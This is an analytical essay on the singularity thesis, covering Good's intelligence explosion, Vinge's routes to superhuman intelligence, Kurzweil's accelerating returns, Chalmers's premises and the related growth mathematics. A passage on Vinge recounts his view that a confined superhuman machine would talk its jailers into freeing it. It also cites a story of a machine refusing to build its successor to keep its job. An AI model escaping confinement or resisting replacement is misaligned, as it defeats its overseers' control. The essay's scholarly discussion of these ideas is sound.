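# The technological singularity and human-machine convergence: the original argument and the evidence for its assumptions

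## What the singularity thesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that people living before it cannot predict what comes after it. Most writers expect the cause to be an intelligence greater than any human's, either in a machine or in a person joined to one. The singularity thesis is the claim that once such an intelligence exists, it will drive ever faster growth in intelligence and technology, beyond what people can predict or follow.

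The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) of his friend, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a formula has no finite value, as 1/x has none when x is zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Ulam's single sentence on the subject contains no argument or date, does not mention thinking machines, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

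The argument about machines came seven years later, in the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the whole idea because of that passage, though the name came later.

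The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and first wrote about the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He compared it there to a black hole, because once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world passes beyond their understanding. Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and separated the idea from von Neumann's remark. Vinge thought von Neumann was still describing normal progress, whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly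 absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave the most widely read definition of the singularity in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil defined it as a future period of change so rapid that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil expected exponential progress in information technology to bring it about, and people to merge with their machines in the process.

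### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s the word "singularity" had so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop it. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine, including the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), had already sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a much stronger one: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion.

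Accelerating Change starts from the observation that technology speeds up its own development, so more change is coming than the recent past suggests. In its strong form, the claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that there is a limit to how well people can predict the future. Human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and a future shaped by better minds would differ in kind. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, since a person who could predict its moves would have to play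 at its level. The example does not fully support the strong claim, because a spectator who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still be fairly sure that it will beat an amateur.

The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky holds it too. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Each improvement would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process would produce minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stopped it.

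Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has to deny both that this arrival makes the future unpredictable and that the new minds would change the pace of doubling.

Any one of the three could also be true while the other two are false. For example, human researchers, growing in number and using better tools, could speed up technological progress for centuries along a curve that forecasters can track. Change would then accelerate without superhuman minds or a barrier to prediction.

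Prediction can fail without any acceleration. Sandberg describes an economic model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price of a good over repeated rounds. For some supply and demand curves, small errors about the current market grow exponentially, so forecasts fail after a certain time even though no one in the model is unusually intelligent. Superhuman minds could also arrive without acceleration. In another of Sandberg's sketches, machine intelligence rises linearly while human intelligence stays level, so machines eventually overtake humans. In *Singularity*, a contribution to an online debate, Vinge (1998) reduced his case to two points, neither of which concerns speed: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and its existence would make progress qualitatively harder to understand. Another message in the debate, also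 headed *Singularity*, quotes Vinge calling very rapid change "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

An intelligence explosion could begin even if growth had been steady or slowing, because it starts only once machines can do the design work. Historical data can therefore probably neither support nor refute it, as Sandberg points out, and the same is true of the limit to prediction. A chart of ever cheaper computing is good evidence for accelerating change but rather weak evidence for Good's argument. The explosion also need not be sudden. *What are the differences between a singularity*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

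### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time stays constant. People easily overlook exponential growth in its early stages. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday, and seven doublings later the pads cover the lake.

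In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The table shows three quantities that each start at 1 and take eight years to reach 2.

| Growth | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| From 2 to 4 | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| From 4 to 8 | 32 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| From 8 to 16 | 64 years | 8 years | 1 year |
| Total | 120 years | 32 years | 15 years |

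The next hyperbolic doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The total time never exceeds 16 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings by year 16, a date called a finite-time singularity.

An exponential curve keeps getting steeper, but its value is finite in every year, and no year stands out from the rest. Kurzweil accepts this. He writes that growth rates will remain finite and that history will appear to break from the viewpoint of people without technological enhancement. His Singularity marks the time when such people can no longer keep up, so dating it requires a judgement about people as much as about the curve.

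One equation produces all three patterns:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of whatever is growing, such as knowledge, technology or the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the scale. The growth exponent p measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further progress, since doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the cases:

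- When p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At p = 0 it is linear, and at p = 1/2 the level rises roughly with the square of time. If p is negative, growth is slower than linear.
- When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date.

This is because the percentage growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, equals kA^(p−1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

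The finite date takes only a few lines to derive. Let A₀ be the starting level and g the starting growth rate, so that g = kA₀^(p−1). Dividing both sides of the equation by A^p and integrating from time 0 to time t gives

A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p) = (p−1)kt

With p above 1, the exponent 1−p is negative, so the term A^(1−p) shrinks to zero as A goes to infinity. What remains is the time at which that happens:

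t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)k) = 1/((p−1)g)

The hyperbolic column of the table uses p = 2 and a starting growth rate of one sixteenth, or 6.25 per cent, a year, for which the formula gives 16 years. A quantity that starts out growing at 3 per cent a year would reach infinity in about 33 years if p were 2, 67 years if p were 1.5, and 333 years if p were 1.1. The date can therefore be far off even when p is above 1, and a modest error in measuring p can move it by decades.

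Some growth is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially but A stays finite at every date. The equation with A^p leaves this possibility out, because any faster-than-exponential growth it produces reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will become infinite, and Sandberg found few if any people who did. Proponents take the infinity as the point by which the formula must have failed. Sandberg compares such formulas to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain mathematical singularities. The singularities show where the theories stop applying but do not count against them elsewhere. Growth formulas have failed in this way before. Several authors, starting in 1960, fitted a hyperbola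 to world population, but population has not followed the curve since 1970.

Some growth economists treat the infinity as grounds for ruling out any p above 1. They also rule out any p below 1, leaving only p = 1. With p below 1, the formula implies that knowledge was zero at some finite time in the past. Sandberg objects that this reasoning requires a simplified model to hold for all time, when a model can describe the present and near future well and break down later.

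The objection is good, but it makes the finite date less informative. Something must change before that date, and the formula does not show how high A will have climbed by then. Ord compares this to the early part of an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it nears a ceiling. A hyperbola could likewise fit for only a short time. It would still describe an enormous rise in capability if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, but only a brief spurt if the ceiling is low.

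### What has to be true

Whether any real process behaves this way is an empirical question. The thesis depends mainly on five assumptions, though its versions do not all depend on the same ones.

1. Growth has been accelerating. Kurzweil's forecasts extend a historical trend, so the trend has to be there. Good's argument could survive without it.

2. Computing hardware will suffice. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He conceded that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the Singularity might never come.

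3. Improvement feeds on itself strongly enough. AI systems that do the research behind better AI systems are engaged in recursive self-improvement, and this loop can explode, merely speed progress up, or fizzle out. It weakens if new ideas become harder to find faster than better researchers can make up for it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production. Software might be enough on its own, or an explosion might need all three.

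4. Rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and proves that if it never drops below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain from each round. Training a new AI model takes time, and building a chip factory takes longer.

5. People can engineer brains and matter. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines depends on this, and so do two of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed, very close links between people and computers and the biological improvement of the human intellect. Another version of the thesis derives transhuman abilities, meaning abilities beyond those of any unaided person, from the power to arrange atoms at will. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could start without either.

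## Good and Vinge: machines that design better machines

Most of Good's 1965 paper is about how a brain, or an artificial network of neurons, might store memories and meanings. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the start, where Good was explaining why an ultraintelligent machine would be worth its enormous cost. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
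2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

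The first step is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. The third is less secure, because the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, while teams design most machines. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still design worse than the organisation that built it. Good's phrase "far surpass" probably covers this, though he did not say by how much the machine must surpass people. The fourth step, the explosion, also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, and Good gave no reason to expect that.

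Good answered two objections. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless because it is easier to make human brains by reproduction. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He offered no calculation, and Bowden's objection would have been reasonable if the step from ordinary to extraordinary ability cost a thousand times as much.

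Later writers often omit the proviso about docility. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both quote Good's paragraph but stop just before the proviso, which makes Good sound surer of a happy outcome than he was. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued the machine at one "megakeynes", a million times the £100 billion or more that an author named Carter had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world. But he wrote that even the sign of this value was uncertain, and that the human race might become redundant. The proviso is also slightly circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and only a fairly docile machine would give them honest advice.

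Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, partly because he expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980 and eventually to run perhaps a million times faster than the brain. He took the cerebral cortex to have about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, working in parallel. He therefore assumed that the machine would be "ultraparallel" too, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking its artificial neurons. He was not certain of this, since a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain made of unreliable ones.

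As for software, Good expected the machine to learn most of what it needed. With the right settings, an artificial neural network would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child is taught. He thought it was already feasible to store enough knowledge, because he estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, but recalling the right one at the right moment was harder. He put the cost of simulating all of a person's neurons at about a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per neuron, and doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes. He hoped that by about 1980 people working very closely with computers would achieve feats impressive enough to attract large grants.

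These are reasons to think an ultraintelligent machine is possible, but they do not show when one would be built. The twentieth century ended without one, which counts against Good's timing but hardly at all against the five steps, because they do not depend on when the first machine arrives.

### Vinge's four routes

Good's explosion starts with a machine. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the text of his NASA symposium paper, widened the argument to any technology that creates greater-than-human intelligence, and listed four ways in which this might happen:

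- People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- The links between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the first three all need better computer hardware, so if hardware stalled, only the biological route would be left.

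Vinge extrapolated from the trend in hardware and expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain, because writing the software would probably involve many false starts. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Vinge's window is consistent with parity in the earlier part of Moravec's range, plus some time for software. If parity came near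 the end of the range, the Singularity would come after 2030.

Vinge added a claim about speed to Good's loop. He argued that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and will probably include the creation of even more intelligent entities in even less time. He compared this to evolution. Animals can adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which can test a design only in the real world. People can run "what if" simulations in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

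The analogy makes one large jump in speed believable, because a similar jump has happened before, but it is weaker support for a series of jumps. Throughout their history, people have solved problems faster than natural selection could, but they have not been able to rebuild their own brains, which is the step that would let each improvement lead to the next.

### Why prediction would fail

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind would be better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

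People could partly predict what a faster human mind would do, because it would do what people do, only sooner. Strongly superhuman minds would be much harder to predict. Vinge expected them to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. People who forecast social change ordinarily assume that society consists of separate people who stay roughly the same from day to day, which might not be true of such minds. Science fiction writers were the first to run into this difficulty. They used to set stories about unimaginable beings millions of years ahead, but now found that their most careful extrapolations led to things they could not describe in the near future. In a later talk, Vinge wrote that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

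This is a good argument against predicting what such minds would want or how they would live together. It is a weaker argument against predictions based on physics, since superhuman minds would still need energy and materials.

Vinge also doubted that anyone could satisfy Good's proviso. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of subjective time, such a prisoner would surely find a way to talk their way out. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competition would favour machines without them. In his view,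 competition would also defeat a ban on the research, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbade the research would only be letting others get there first.

### Intelligence amplification

Good had written that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in a very close, "biomechanical" relationship. He saw this as an intermediate stage, but Vinge treated it as a separate route to the Singularity, and so was the first to make human-machine convergence part of the thesis. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification (IA), and he mainly meant the routes through networks and interfaces.

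Vinge argued that every improvement in how people find and share information already adds something to natural intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He also thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier road than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. Building on a working mind ought to be easier, in his view, than finding out exactly what a mind is and then making one.

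Some of the projects Vinge proposed were quite ordinary. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a person and a computer. Group software could help a team work as a "combination organism" more effective than its members. He thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and that people vastly underestimated it.

Vinge's other proposals involved direct connections to the nervous system. Slow links into the brain looked feasible to him because the brain learns so well that the electrodes might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons. Even 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had had a stroke. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones would be far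 harder still. Because such a channel is of little use unless the brain can make sense of its signals, Vinge thought it might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was the safer approach, since people would take part in the result, but he ended up unsure. He worried that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite" with the competitive instincts humans evolved over millions of years, and that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder.

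Chalmers later gave a reason to think convergence would not last. He agreed that people with enhanced brains might discover further enhancements and so begin an intelligence explosion. But he expected enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage". Biological tissue is slow, and the brain's architecture may also set limits, so beyond some point wholly artificial systems would probably surpass enhanced brains.

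### What would show that no singularity is coming

In 1993 Vinge had already described what would follow if brains turned out to be too powerful for computers to match. Improvement in hardware would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further improvement required. There would be some very powerful computers, and nothing would ever "wake up". He developed the idea in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) supposed that people never find out how to write the software, and listed the symptoms in roughly the order in which they would appear:

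- Large software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until walking away is the only option.
- Attempts at total automation go badly wrong. His example was air traffic control, where a human controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point.
- Demand for better hardware falls, because nobody can make proper use of it, and manufacturers slow down.
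- Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight, and research on the underlying materials stagnates too.

Data storage and other simple, regular hardware would be the last to stop improving. People would have superb entertainment and huge databases, but they would lack the software to exploit the databases. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around asking where the Singularity was.

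The list makes the thesis easier to test because it gives a cause as well as an outcome. A slowdown caused by transistor physics, while demand for chips kept growing, would not be the failure Vinge described. The symptoms would be evidence against the first three routes, but their absence would not confirm the thesis, because software might still improve for decades without setting off a runaway. Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

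### The speed argument

Vinge wrote of a "still-shorter time scale" without saying how much shorter. Two other writers tried to work it out. The first was the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) laid out a series of milestones. They included a machine with roughly a person's problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science, then one as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, and finally one many times more capable than that community. This sequence fixes the weak point in Good's third step, because the explosion starts only when the machines match the community that has been designing them.

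In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate depends on how many researchers are at work. When artificial researchers equal the human ones in number, the research community is twice as large and the halving time falls to two years. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. In symbols, let c be the size of the research community, with the human community counting as 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then

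dc/dt = sx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here s is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If s is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human researchers provide. The constant a is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c is 1. Dividing the second equation by the first shows how x depends on c, and putting the result back into the first gives

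dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + s

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the community grows hyperbolically with a growth exponent of 2. Its size reaches infinity in less than five years if s is 1, about 11 years if s is 0.1, and just over 21 years if s is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the date by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so the hardware for ten thousand brains would cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million forty years later. If spending from that point is ten million dollars a year, s is 0.1 and the infinity comes in about 2036. This assumes that the software is ready in time. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might be 1 to 50 years away.

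He did not take the infinity literally. He thought the part of the equations most likely to break down was the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even this forecast relies on the equations very close to the point where he expected them to fail, because in his model c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity, when computing has become almost 9,000 times cheaper.

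Yudkowsky's version, from a 1996 web essay that Chalmers quotes, has faster researchers in place of more of them. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that the people doing the work are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the next in six months. The total is

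2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the researchers run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. This is hyperbolic growth again, with an exponent of 2.

The same year, Yudkowsky put a shorter version into *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. He assumed a doubling time of eighteen months and calculated that computing power would go to infinity three years after computers matched human researchers. Assuming also that the brain performed 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day 10^12, he arrived at a date of about 2025. He called these arguments "totally implausible", considering them too optimistic because a dish of bacteria, which also grows by doubling, does not outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think.

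The economist Robin Hanson challenged the argument two years later. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. It gave no reason to think that the eighteen-month doubling would continue forever, or that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers and the same doubling time. It also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, most importantly for Good's argument, any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. Yudkowsky was still confident in the conclusion. He wrote that with computing power equal to a brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a transhuman intelligence within five years, and the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

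The illustration does bring out a real distinction between designers who use better computers and designers who run on them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explained it with the chip maker Intel, whose engineers already use computers to design computers. He imagined giving the engineers computers from ten years in the future, or limiting them to machines from ten years in the past. He expected that chips would still double in about seventeen months with the newer machines or nineteen with the older ones, instead of eighteen. When a reader objected that old machines could not simulate modern chip designs, he replied that Intel would just buy more of them. He admitted that he was guessing, but this is a good test for any supposed feedback loop. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, then chips from six doublings ahead would make their whole economy run 64 times faster.

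Even then, the loop depends on everything else speeding up with the engineers. Yudkowsky had to assume robots and sensors that improve as fast as the chips, and he called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". Delays that can be overcome by thought would hardly matter, since researchers running 1,000 times faster would finish ten years of work in less than four days. But faster thought would not shorten the fixed time that an experiment or a factory takes. Yudkowsky also made a point much like Vinge's about the dog, that although a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, four years of its thought do not equal one year of a person's.

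### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will create AI before long.
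2. If they do, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He deliberately chose looser timescales than Good and Vinge. He thought software was the main bottleneck and distrusted forecasts based on hardware. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

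Each line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that might prevent a singularity, the argument would be true but almost empty. If cleverer systems turn out to be unable to design still cleverer ones, that counts as a false premise rather than a defeater.

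For the first premise, Chalmers relied mainly on the claim that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that intelligence might have evolved extremely rarely, and that anyone able to ask the question would be living in one of the places where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) accepted that this raised enough doubt to keep the evolutionary argument secondary.

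The second premise holds if people create AI by an "extendible" method, one that is easy to improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because having sex more skillfully does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains is not extendible either, because greater accuracy would not by itself produce minds better than the originals. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

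The argument depends most heavily on its third premise, Good's explosion. Chalmers supported it with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the gains compound, and the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If instead the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the process can still go on for ever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

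Even with proportionality, the explosion could be slow. If every generation took two years, 49 generations would take almost a century. If each system were also twice as fast as its designer, the 49 generations would take less than four years. Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion because either could happen without the other.

He gave two main reasons to believe the thesis. The first is that small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing came up with the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. The second is that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of possible intelligence. The first reason is fairly weak. A computer of Turing's day was a great invention, but it was not more intelligent than Turing, so the example shows little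 about the ability to design intelligence. The second reason makes it likely that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how hard each further step would be.

Another problem is that if the thesis is true on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers answered that the scale has to match ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well, and that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability, such as programming, where a system that is better at it is also proportionately better at making systems that have it. Other abilities would also grow explosively if they were correlated with that one. Chalmers thought such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

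Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption, and it is a natural target for sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad (2024). Chalmers was mildly disappointed that most of the 26 commentaries he replied to in 2012 did not address it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest, pointing out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since each system in the series must beat its designer by some fixed minimum. That answers the objection logically, but leaves open whether such a series of systems can exist.

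A teacher in the audience at one of his talks constructed an argument about teaching with the same form as Good's. The teacher defined a superteacher as one whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains anyway. A defender of Good can reply that AI designers are free to change the brain itself, but then needs evidence that such changes will keep producing gains.

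In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the question as one about returns on investment, asking how much further a system improves when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He described two extremes. In one, useful results need exponentially more work, so w units of work produce an improvement of only log(w). A million units would then produce an improvement of 6 (in base 10), and reinvesting that 6 would raise it to about 6.000003. In the other, a system could rewrite its own software, or get far more hardware, and quickly become good enough to do it again. As evidence for high returns he offered human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one before it. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified", and the evidence concerns natural selection rather than engineering. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believes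 in, so that historical data could rule some of the curves out. Later estimates of the returns to AI research attempt something similar.

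## Kurzweil: accelerating technology and the merger of people with machines

Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines take over the design of machines. Kurzweil thinks the same kind of feedback has operated since life began. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution uses the methods developed at one stage to create the next, so each stage tends to take less time than the last. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. Once DNA could store the results of earlier evolution, the main animal body plans appeared within tens of millions of years. People then began to make technology, and each generation of engineers has used the previous generation's tools to build better ones.

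The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because of this feedback, and that the rate of improvement itself rises. He argues that the rate rises because people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. His example in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the computer industry, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by the time he wrote.

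### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepted that no single technology can grow exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, because parts of a transistor would by then be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that computing as a whole would keep growing, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off.

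As evidence, Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They used five technologies in turn:

1. electromechanical calculators, like those used in the US census of 1890
2. computers built from relays, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
3. vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
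4. separate transistors, used in the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes

Computing speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Because the brain is three-dimensional, Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to replace flat chips with three-dimensional circuits. He favoured circuits made of carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, and estimated that a cubic inch of this circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

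Four replacements are good evidence that growth can outlast any one technology, but weaker evidence that the next technology will arrive on time. Kurzweil answered that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until food and space run out, while technology draws on better tools and human ingenuity, which he considered relatively unbounded. Better tools help engineers look for a successor to the flat chip, but they cannot guarantee that a cheap one exists.

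He also fitted a formula to the data. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

He took one human brain to perform 10^16 calculations a second and all human brains together to perform 10^26, which gave him these dates:

| Computing power | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
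| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | 1 cent | 2037 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |

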